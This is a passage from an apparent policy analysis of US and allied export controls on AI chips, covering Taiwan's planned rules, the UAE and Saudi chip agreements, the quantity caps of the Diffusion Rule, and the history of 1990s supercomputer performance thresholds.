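In its explanation, BIS does not identify the qualifying countries or an official who decides for exporters relying on equivalent controls rather than on the supplement. A company may have to compare the two laws itself, and BIS could later disagree with its conclusion. Blank Rome calls the exclusions "highly complex".

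### Taiwan's planned controls on AI hardware

Taiwan is preparing controls on AI chips themselves, but mainly because of a trade agreement. Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin said in an interview on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list. Sending restricted AI hardware to China would then become a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Kung tied the plan to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. He gave no start date.

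Taiwanese prosecutors currently have to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*, a United Daily News (聯合新聞網) report on a June 2026 parliamentary hearing, explains why. Illegally exporting strategic goods to a "controlled area" carries up to five years in prison, while doing so elsewhere brings a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million. For China, the restrictions cover only 12 kinds of goods, such as wafer-polishing machines, and not chips.

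Members of the ruling party want to go further than the ministry. 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸* reports that their bill would set maximum penalties of ten years in prison and NT$10 million in fines, and would cover goods that reach China through third countries. The ministry prefers to use its existing powers and start with high-end chips and advanced computing, according to 聯合新聞網's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸*. At a public hearing on 2 November, the law professor 林勤富 pointed out that Taiwan's list has no counterpart to 3A090. 呂's *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體* also reports his argument that fines should rise with the value of the goods. In a smuggling case involving the American server maker Supermicro, the supposed South-East Asian buyer had ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Taiwan's present fines are trivial compared with that sum.

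Taiwan had not brought in the new controls by 30 November 2026, when peoplenews.tw's *技嘉GB300捲流向中國疑雲* reported that the government had announced no tightening, even after a server made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte turned up in a Chinese company's loan documents. Gigabyte said it had shipped the machine to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with the necessary permits. If so, a Taiwanese licence requirement might not have stopped the diversion, because it happened after an apparently lawful export.

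According to the ministry's account in 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級*, the trade agreement includes keeping Taiwan's rules consistent with the US foreign direct product rule and setting up administrative and criminal enforcement. The account mentions no American licence relief in return. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that Taiwan got a cut in US tariffs to 15 per cent in exchange for, among other things, investment in American industry. Taiwanese buyers already face no country-wide licence requirement for AI chips, so the US has little relief left to offer them.

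Taiwan has a good claim under IEC. In February 2026 it added 18 items to its control list, mostly 3D printers, chipmaking equipment and quantum components, according to 聯合新聞網's *高科技出口管制 增18項*. BIS controlled the same types of goods in September 2024, when Taiwan was not in the IEC table.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. The State Department launched it in December 2025. It works through a political declaration rather than a treaty, and exemptions from AI chip export controls do not depend on membership.

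Singapore's experience is the best evidence that membership brings no legal exemption. Singapore was among the first signatories, yet eleven months later BIS listed it among five countries whose buyers need a licence. Its ministries would have had less reason for the talks with Washington described in unwire.hk's *美國堵中國遠程租用 AI 算力漏洞 新加坡等 5 國晶片出口須申請許可* (2026) if membership carried an exemption.

Membership may still help when BIS reviews applications from the five case by case. A member could cite its work in the group as evidence of cooperation, but BIS has not promised to count it.

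### The EU's authorisation for close partners

Allies also exempt the United States from their own controls. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation includes a general export authorisation, EU001, which lets exporters in any member state send most controlled goods without an individual licence to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Exporters must notify their national authority and may not use EU001 if they know the goods are meant for certain military or weapons uses.

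EU001 resembles AIA more than IEC because it lists countries without requiring them to match a particular European control. Taiwan and South Korea are not on the list, regardless of their laws. The European Commission can add or remove destinations to keep the authorisation limited to low-risk trade.

EU001 covers an AI chip if the chip's technical specification places it on the EU's control list but not among the sensitive goods that the authorisation excludes. Exporters normally need no EU licence for a chip that is not on the list. In either case, the EAR still apply to a resale of Nvidia chips.

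### The data centre moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, would use the same idea for a much wider purpose. It would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centres. Section 4 would then stop American hardware from going to AI projects in countries without such laws.

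The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centres or in training or running AI models "at scale". The ban would cover every country without laws "comparable" to those that the bill demands of Congress. It would apply from the day of enactment, with no waiver, licence procedure or exception for allies. The United States would not yet have those laws either, so officials would have to compare foreign statutes with a list of aims.

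Germany and Japan would both struggle:

| What the laws must ensure | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval of AI products before release | The EU's AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems, but developers carry out most of them themselves. | The AI law of 2025 relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. |
| Workers benefit: no job losses to AI, and the wealth is shared | Works councils bargain over large redundancies, but no law guarantees either result. | Courts restrict dismissals, but no law guarantees either result. |
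| No increase in consumers' utility bills | No general guarantee. | No general guarantee. |
| No added harm to the climate or environment | The Energy Efficiency Act sets standards for data centres, including the use of renewable power. | The government sets efficiency targets for operators. |
| Local communities can approve or reject a data centre | Municipalities control local plans, but generally cannot veto a project that fits one. | Local governments have weaker powers. |
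| No government subsidy | No ban; public money paid for JUPITER, a supercomputer used for AI. | No ban; the state has subsidised AI cloud providers. |
| Union jobs with strong labour standards | Unions are strong, but the law does not require union labour. | The law does not require union labour. |

If "comparable" means matching every item, neither country would qualify, and probably no other ally would either. Germany comes closer on energy and local planning but fails on approval before release and on subsidies, where partial credit makes little sense. A Secretary who read the word loosely could exempt Germany for its general approach to regulation, but the same reasoning could apply to many other countries. The bill doesn't specify which reading is correct.

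The bill defines an AI data centre partly by size, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but only for section 3. Section 4 does not define the term, so an exporter would not know whether a small German university cluster counted.

The bill's conditions also have little to do with diversion. A German law on electricity bills would not stop anyone from moving chips to China or renting them to a Chinese company. The bill appears intended to stop developers from escaping American safeguards by building abroad, and to press other countries to adopt similar ones. A strict reading makes sense for that purpose, but it would immediately cut off close allies.

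### Who decides, and how a country loses its status

Exporters can easily use the existing arrangements when an official has already published a list of countries, but the arrangements become uncertain when someone has to compare two legal systems.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Standard | How a country loses relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| License Exception IEC | BIS, item by item | Equivalent controls on the same items; no published criteria | BIS revises the table. |
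| Equipment rule, named countries | BIS | Membership of export control regimes and authority to control the tools | BIS amends the supplement. |
| Equipment rule, equivalent controls | No one named; in practice the exporter first, then BIS | Equivalent controls on the tools in question | The country repeals or weakens its controls, or BIS decides that they fall short. |
| EU001 | European Commission | Low-risk trade; no matching law required | The Commission removes it from the list. |
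| Moratorium bill | Secretary of Commerce | Laws "comparable" to those demanded of Congress | The country's laws cease to be comparable; no procedure stated. |

A government can repeal its controls or stop enforcing them while staying on a published list, and exporters may keep relying on the list until officials change it. The IEC regulation does not require BIS to review its table at fixed intervals or to collect figures on how many licences a partner refuses. BIS could use those figures to see whether the partner was stopping the shipments BIS would have stopped, but the partner would have to agree to share them.

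## Quantity limits and negotiated agreements

BIS can count the chips in an order more easily than it can judge whether an ally's export law matches U.S. law. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set quantity limits for buyers outside its 18 listed partners. The Trump administration abandoned those limits and has instead negotiated with individual governments, mainly in the Gulf, over how many chips their companies may import and what the United States gets in return.

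### Ceilings for buyers and countries

Buyers in most countries could have had a modest number of chips without a licence. License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) covered up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Neither the buyer nor its owner could have its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. The allowance equals about 1,700 H100s and is more than twice the 12 million TPP that BIS now treats as significant when a data centre supplies it to Chinese customers.

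Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds that exporters could spread this amount over any number of shipments. Each seller could total its own deliveries, but only the buyer would know what other sellers had sent.

A larger order needed a licence and counted against the allocation of the buyer's country. The rule set each country's allocation at 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS planned to post a running total on its website. It also required a purchase order or contract with each application, which would have made it harder to reserve allocation for chips that the applicant might never buy.

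Because BIS set the cap in TPP, the cap would have covered fewer chips as chips became faster. Nvidia's GB300, a successor to the B200, has a TPP of about 60,000 based on the company's figures for 4-bit arithmetic, so about 13,000 of them would have used up a country's whole allocation.

A government could double its country's cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says these arrangements would align the country's efforts on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. Clean energy has no bearing on whether chips leak to China, so the Biden administration, like its successor, was willing to include other policy aims in chip negotiations, though on a much smaller scale.

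| Limit | Who it covered | Figure | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPP exception | One buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
| Country cap | All licensed buyers in a country, except validated end users | 790 million TPP, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government arrangement | The same buyers | Twice the basic cap | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | About 5.1 billion TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
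| Universal validated end user | One company worldwide | Under 7% of its computing power in any one country off the partner list, and 25% in all of them together | 70,000 and 250,000, for a company that owns 1 million |

### Validated end users

The largest buyers could avoid the country cap because BIS explained that chips sent to validated end users would not count against the host country's allocation. Companies could apply for this status, and once BIS had vetted them, they no longer needed a licence for each shipment.

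BIS created two versions for data centres. Companies based in the United States or a listed partner country could apply for universal status, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced computing power in the United States and the listed partners, and less than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States.

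Companies from nearly anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for national status, which let each one install up to 320,000 H100 equivalents in a given country by the end of 2027. Morrison Foerster says that BIS set these allocations one generation behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

In Portugal, for instance, all ordinary licensed buyers together could have imported 50,000 H100s over three years. Two Portuguese data centre companies with national status could each have imported another 320,000, and an American cloud company with a million H100s could have added nearly 70,000 more. The country cap therefore limited only the buyers that BIS had not vetted, not the country's total imports. This makes sense if the concern is a shell company ordering chips for someone else. It does much less to limit very large clusters outside the United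 States, which BIS tried to control through the limits on each company.

To qualify, applicants had to meet requirements on ownership, personnel, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services. BIS recognised that one company may own the chips in a data centre while others own the building, guard it or run the software. The chip owner had to apply and identify the other companies, and BIS could ask them for written assurances.

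A percentage limit is harder to check than a chip count because it depends on the size of the company's whole fleet, which only the company knows from day to day. If the company retired old machines in Virginia, its share abroad would rise even if it shipped no chips.

The November 2026 rule removed both the LPP exception and the validated end user programme for data centres, as Holland & Knight notes. Most countries gained because they now face no cap. But BIS did not replace the LPP exception for small orders to the five countries it added to the licence requirement. A Malaysian university that wants one server with eight H100s must apply for a licence, although the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy 200 such servers a year without one.

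### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration came close to restoring limits by quantity. In March 2026, news organisations reported on a draft rule with three levels:

- up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, quick approval
- above 1,000, authorisation in advance and site inspections
- from 200,000, assurances from the buyer's government and investment in the United States

Measured by TPP, a GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s, so the steps fell at about 3,800 and 760,000 H100s. For the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training, the ratio is closer to 2.5. The first step was more than twice the old LPP limit, but the buyer would still have needed approval. The top level began at more than twice the amount that a national validated end user could have installed in one country.

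The draft set the strictest requirements for the buyers who could do the most with the chips, and officials could have assigned any order to the right level before shipment. But a buyer might have placed several orders of 1,000 through different subsidiaries, so BIS would have needed a rule for adding up the purchases of related companies. The investment requirement is harder to defend as a response to size, because a cluster of 200,000 chips poses the same risk of misuse whether or not its owner has also paid for a data centre in Texas.

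The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A BIS rule covering only the United Arab Emirates had taken effect on 10 July.

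### What the Gulf states were promised

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced AI chips since the October 2023 rule. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists both among the countries that rule covered and says that BIS would presume approval for destinations outside the arms-embargoed group. The Diffusion Rule would also have set caps for the two countries, whose governments wanted far more chips than the caps would have allowed. They had the chance to negotiate when President Trump visited the region. His visit began on 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

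The US and UAE governments announced a framework for technology cooperation on 15 May 2025. Its main project was a data centre site in Abu Dhabi, planned to start with 1 gigawatt of power and grow to 5. The White House said that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and protect US technology from diversion. The UAE also promised to build, finance or invest in US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported that the two governments had provisionally agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company. If the chips were B200s, that would be over a million H100 equivalents a year by total processing performance (TPP), more than 20 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed ordinary buyers in the UAE over three years.

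The main recipient in Saudi Arabia was Humain, an AI company the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had just set up. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand processors over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s, or about 68,000 H100 equivalents. Saudi Arabia promised large investments in the United States during the same visit, and the two governments signed a separate AI partnership in November 2025.

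### The licences

Exporters still needed licences, and these came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved the first Nvidia sales under the UAE agreement after the Emiratis made firm plans for matching investment. The approvals were for American companies' projects in the UAE, not for G42. Microsoft later said it had received licences in September for the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. That is about 19,000 H100s.

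In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That is about 130,000 H100 equivalents per company, more than double the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. Even so, at about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 GB300s would use only about 7 per cent of the first gigawatt planned in Abu Dhabi.

The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the details. BIS normally keeps licence conditions confidential. Morgan Lewis says some UAE companies have built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and expects Washington to look for similar systems at other companies in the region.

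The licences let BIS release chips in batches and hold back the next batch if a buyer broke its promises. In July 2026 BIS gave up much of that control over the UAE's largest buyers.

### Who is exempt in the UAE

Although the UAE has moved into group A:5, a buyer there still needs a licence for advanced chips unless BIS has approved that buyer by name. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the approved buyers.

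| Recipient in the UAE | Position |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Exempt |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Exempt |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42, its cloud company | Exempt until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed; BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
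| State-owned companies and government contractors that BIS has not listed | Licence needed |
| Other companies, including American ones | Licence needed |

The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. An exporter must check that the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. Conventus Law (2026) warns that checking the purchaser is not enough.

Sellers can usually do this quickly, but it is harder when the buyer is a cloud company. Core42 rents its machines to customers, most of whom are unlikely to be on the list. The EAR ordinarily treat the person who receives the goods as the end user, which here would be Core42. But in November 2026 BIS applied the term to a Chinese company that uses most of a data centre's computing power remotely. If it took the same view of customers in the UAE, Core42 could lose the exemption for any machines it bought mainly to serve an unlisted Emirati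 company.

An unlisted company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. BIS says it will consider US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. But it publishes no security standard comparable to the one for validated end users, so an applicant can't know in advance what will be enough.

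The exemption for listed companies has no cap on the number of chips. The supplement that lists them does not require recipients of AI chips to report to BIS or meet any particular security standard. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so the list does not tie their chips to a particular building. By contrast, the supplier of an American-owned data centre in Malaysia must report each shipment to BIS monthly. G42 may have extensive obligations to the US government under its earlier licences or the 2025 framework, but a seller cannot find them in the regulation.

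Listed companies remain subject to the EAR's controls on particular uses and users, so Core42 would still need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

Any recipient with an American parent is exempt in the five countries added in November, including Malaysia, but in the UAE only the eight named companies and their subsidiaries are. A smaller American cloud company therefore faces a stricter rule in the UAE, which BIS counts among its closest partners, than in Malaysia, which BIS considers a diversion risk.

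### G42's deadline

BIS wrote in the preamble to the July rule that G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but did not explain what that means. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously or how it served national security.

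The companies could incorporate in an American state, move their headquarters, sell a majority stake to an American owner, or put sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. Incorporation would be cheap but would leave the same people in control of the machines. A majority sale would give BIS an American owner to hold responsible. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about a sale. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and kept its options under review.

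The binding text, a note to the list, is simpler than the preamble. Under it, the two companies' authorisation "shall automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention their nationality, so even if G42 became fully American, BIS would still have to act to keep it on the list.

The political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its access than to restructure G42 for it. She expects the ambiguity to last as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk. That seems plausible, because a vague condition lets the US government demand more later without changing the rule.

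Saudi Arabia has no such list. It remains subject to the ordinary licence requirement, though Saudi applicants have a presumption of approval. EnterpriseAM describes the UAE's access as the broadest in the Gulf. Morgan Lewis expects BIS to use the UAE rule as its template if it offers comparable treatment to other Gulf states or strategic partners.

### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also promotes chip sales through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. The programme invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. The government can back selected packages with diplomatic support and federal finance such as loans and guarantees.

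The programme does not change who needs a licence, because the order requires the packages to comply with export controls and policies on end users. A package for Germany would need no licence, while one for a Thai company would. BIS might look more favourably on an approved package when it reviews licence applications case by case, but the order does not guarantee this.

A package could still avoid the requirement if an American company owned and ran the data centre in Thailand, because the exemption for American-owned recipients would then apply. The programme may therefore favour deals in which the foreign customer rents computing power instead of buying the machines. Washington would find such a data centre easier to supervise, but governments that want to own their AI infrastructure would get less from the deal.

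### Leverage

The US can demand a lot from buyers because they have few alternatives. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips (which include the B200 and GB300) for training, and that AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same US approvals. A buyer that wants hundreds of thousands of chips over several years also has a reason to keep its promises until the last shipment arrives.

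G42 is the best evidence that this pressure works. It had Chinese investments and used Chinese equipment, and American officials worried that technology would leak to China through it. In late 2023 G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and it sold its Chinese holdings soon after. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, with the support of both governments. A general country rule would not have changed G42's conduct this way, because a company cannot improve its position under such a rule by dropping a supplier.

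An agreement can also give American officials a right to inspect sites, which an ordinary sale to Germany does not. BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with local authorities. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, defended the July rule on security grounds and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. He has an obvious interest in defending the rule, though his company also has more to lose than most from breaking its terms.

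Washington's leverage weakens with each delivery of chips. If G42's exemption lapses in April 2027, its suppliers will need licences for new chips, but the lapse alone will not take away those already installed. The July rule made this problem worse by removing the cap, so G42 can import as many chips as it can buy and power before the deadline.

### Commercial terms and unequal treatment

Matching investment is the weakest part of the bargain as a security measure, because an Emirati-funded data centre in Ohio does not make it harder to smuggle chips out of Abu Dhabi. Supporters could argue that matching investment keeps computing power growing as fast in the United States as in the Gulf. The limits on universal validated end users served the same purpose, but they were based on where chips were located. An investment pledge may pay for American data centres that someone would have built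 anyway, and officials have no good way to check.

Investment in the United States might also give Washington leverage. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased space in Minneapolis, so it has American assets that US courts can reach. This is a reason to require US assets from the company that receives the chips, but not to count a government's general investment, such as the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

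ECRA allows BIS to pursue foreign policy as well as security, so BIS may lawfully reward a friendly government. The July rule gives the UAE's role in the US war against Iran as one reason for the change. ECRA also forbids BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. A buyer's investment in its own American data centre is probably not a fee, but it becomes easier to argue that it is one as officials come closer to setting an amount for each licence.

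The agreements also favour rich countries. The UAE could offer a large investment budget and military cooperation, which Thailand and Brazil cannot match. BIS did not give those two countries the chance to make an offer when it added them to the licence requirement. Singaporean companies must apply for each purchase because of the risk of diversion, while G42 and the Emirati armed forces do not have to. BIS saw a similar risk in the UAE, which it described as a highly connected logistics hub whose favourable status smuggling networks might exploit, but it trusted the Emirati authorities to help stop them.

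Besides preventing diversion, caps can also limit how much computing power is exposed to war in one country. In March 2026, during the Iran war, attacks hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore some of the data held there. The Diffusion Rule would have barred any one company from putting more than 7 per cent of its computing power in a single country such as the UAE. The July exemption has no such limit, so American companies and their insurers must decide how many chips to place within range of Iranian missiles.

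## Tests based on chip performance

An older and simpler test than a cap on the number of chips a country can have is to require a licence for any machine above a set level of computing power. The US government applied such a test to supercomputers throughout the 1990s, and auditors who followed it closely showed how quickly hardware limits go out of date.

### Four tiers of countries

Exporters in the 1990s rated a computer by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula multiplied each processor's top speed by a factor for the length of the numbers in the calculation:

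L = 1/3 + (length in bits) / 96

An earlier measure counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, and a 16-bit operation as half. Total processing performance (TPP), today's measure for AI chips, gives shorter numbers less weight than the earlier one did, counting a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one.

After a review in 1995, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The system took effect in January 1996.

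| Tier | Countries | When a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programmes |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya and a few others | Sales essentially prohibited |

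Two years later, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system. *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials had classified each country by six criteria: its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation regimes, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions, and its licensing history. Unlike BIS's unexplained list of AI partners in 2025, these criteria showed a government what it could improve, such as its export controls.

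Allies in tier 1 could buy any American computer without a licence, but sellers still had to record the buyer, the address and the intended use of every machine above 2,000 MTOPS. They also had to report unlicensed sales to the Commerce Department each quarter. GAO found the reports incomplete. One company had named a single reseller although it used several, and another had given "resale" as the end use. Officials in partner countries told GAO that they did not enforce American reexport controls on computers that had arrived without a US licence. GAO could not establish whether buyers in tier 1 had improperly passed machines on.

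The tiers greatly reduced the paperwork. Commerce approved 395 licences for such computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, and 72 per cent of the machines sold abroad between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 1. But companies shipped 77 to China without individual licences, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

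Congress had already tightened the rules for tier 3 in the defence authorisation act of November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery. Before raising the notification limit, the President had to report to Congress on foreign suppliers, on all the military uses of computers at the new level, and on how those uses would affect US security.

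Buyers could get around the notice requirement by upgrading machines after purchase. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a House of Representatives report on China, cites a Defense Department study that described how a buyer could order a machine below the 7,000 MTOPS limit, then add processors that were each too slow to need notice. When GAO asked agencies for cases of countries secretly upgrading American machines in breach of the controls, they provided none, though they were not well placed to find any.

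### Looking for a workable limit

The administration took its thresholds largely from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The study begins with three conditions for a limit on hardware to make sense. Some important military problem must be impossible, or much harder, to solve without a fast computer. Some hostile country must have the scientists and the forces to pursue that problem. And the computers must have features that let governments control them.

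The researchers used these conditions to set a lower and an upper bound for a workable limit. Below the lower bound, computers were so small, cheap and numerous, and passed through so many resellers, that no realistic effort could stop them spreading. A limit above the upper bound would release machines that foreign weapons designers needed.

In mid-1995 the gap was narrow. Goodman and his colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a cluster of uses in military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. By that forecast, uncontrollable computers would be fast enough for both clusters within five years, and a limit could protect only uses that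 needed faster machines. They recommended a review at least every 12 months.

GAO thought the study had not justified its conclusions. The study offered no data to show that computers below its lower bound could not be controlled, and its tests were vague, putting the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when the study treated anything below 4,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable.

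GAO's second objection, which matters more for any capability test, was that the Stanford team had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the computers. The Departments had asked for this assessment, but the government did not systematically collect the information the team needed. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat either, because nobody had asked it to. GAO's companion report of the same date, *Export Controls* (1998), on security risks and foreign suppliers, found that nuclear weapons were the only area in which the government had worked out how countries of concern would use computers at given speeds.

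The Energy Department finished that nuclear study in June 1998, two and a half years after the new limits took effect. It found that a computer's value to a weapons programme depended on the weapon's design and, even more, on having good data from past tests. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998. A country building its first crude weapon could manage with personal computers. The same machine was therefore much more useful to some countries than to others, yet all tier 3 countries had the same limit.

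Commerce replied that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military uses, and that buying a fast computer would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. When GAO asked for the research behind these claims, Commerce cited only the Stanford study. In its list of critical technologies, the Defense Department described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

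The Stanford researchers also became less confident. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls still viable but much weaker than in the past. They could find plenty of military uses for high-performance computing, but it was getting harder to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that would be seriously delayed by denying that country a controllable level of computing.

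### Limits that followed the market

Successive administrations repeatedly raised the limits. The right-hand column below shows some of the military uses that the computers could support. It comes from *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to a Senate committee.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 | Military uses newly below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Design of the Joint Strike Fighter (4,000 to 6,000) |
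| By January 2000 | 12,300 | Modelling of shallow water for submarine design (8,000 to 9,000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Simulating turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions (15,500 to 17,500) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Submarine design (from about 21,000) and automatic target recognition (from 24,000) |

The President conceded in July 1999 that computers in the newly decontrolled range had important military uses, and that he would have kept controls on them if they had not been so widely available. The administration judged availability by manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-market processors rather than by sales. In August 2000, for instance, it expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001 and set the new limit just above that. GAO asked for a definition of when a product becomes uncontrollable. Commerce based its definition on sales volume, processor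 type and ease of assembly, but gave no numbers.

The reports Congress had demanded did little to slow the increases in the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit, and the President's August report covered 22 of them. It named no country that could use such machines in a particular weapons programme and said nothing specific about the effect on US security. The next administration raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO again found the increase "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's news report *GAO*.

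### Clusters and the metric

By 2000, engineers could exceed the limits by linking uncontrolled computers into clusters. These clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for tier 3 was 28,000. A research centre in Bangalore had one, and another Indian institution, which the Commerce Department had listed as a proliferation risk, advertised its own cluster design. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from linking many uncontrolled ones.

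Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because staff without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A cluster's rating also overstates how useful it is for problems whose parts must exchange data constantly. But the officials said that people in China and India already had the expertise to build clusters, so the limit made extra work for those countries rather than stopping them.

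CTP was a poor measure of even a single machine's real performance. It depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of memory and of the computer's internal connections. Government and industry experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced CTP in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to the change. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that ordinary processors had gained fast circuits for the short numbers used in video and sound. CTP counted operations on these numbers, which overstated the machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish cheap commodity systems from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and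 mattered more to weapons designers.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second)

The weight was 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. With the limit at 0.75, a machine with vector processors needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine needed one above 2.5 trillion. BIS based the limit partly on the clusters that China had already built. It considered including memory and interconnection speeds, but found that these were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

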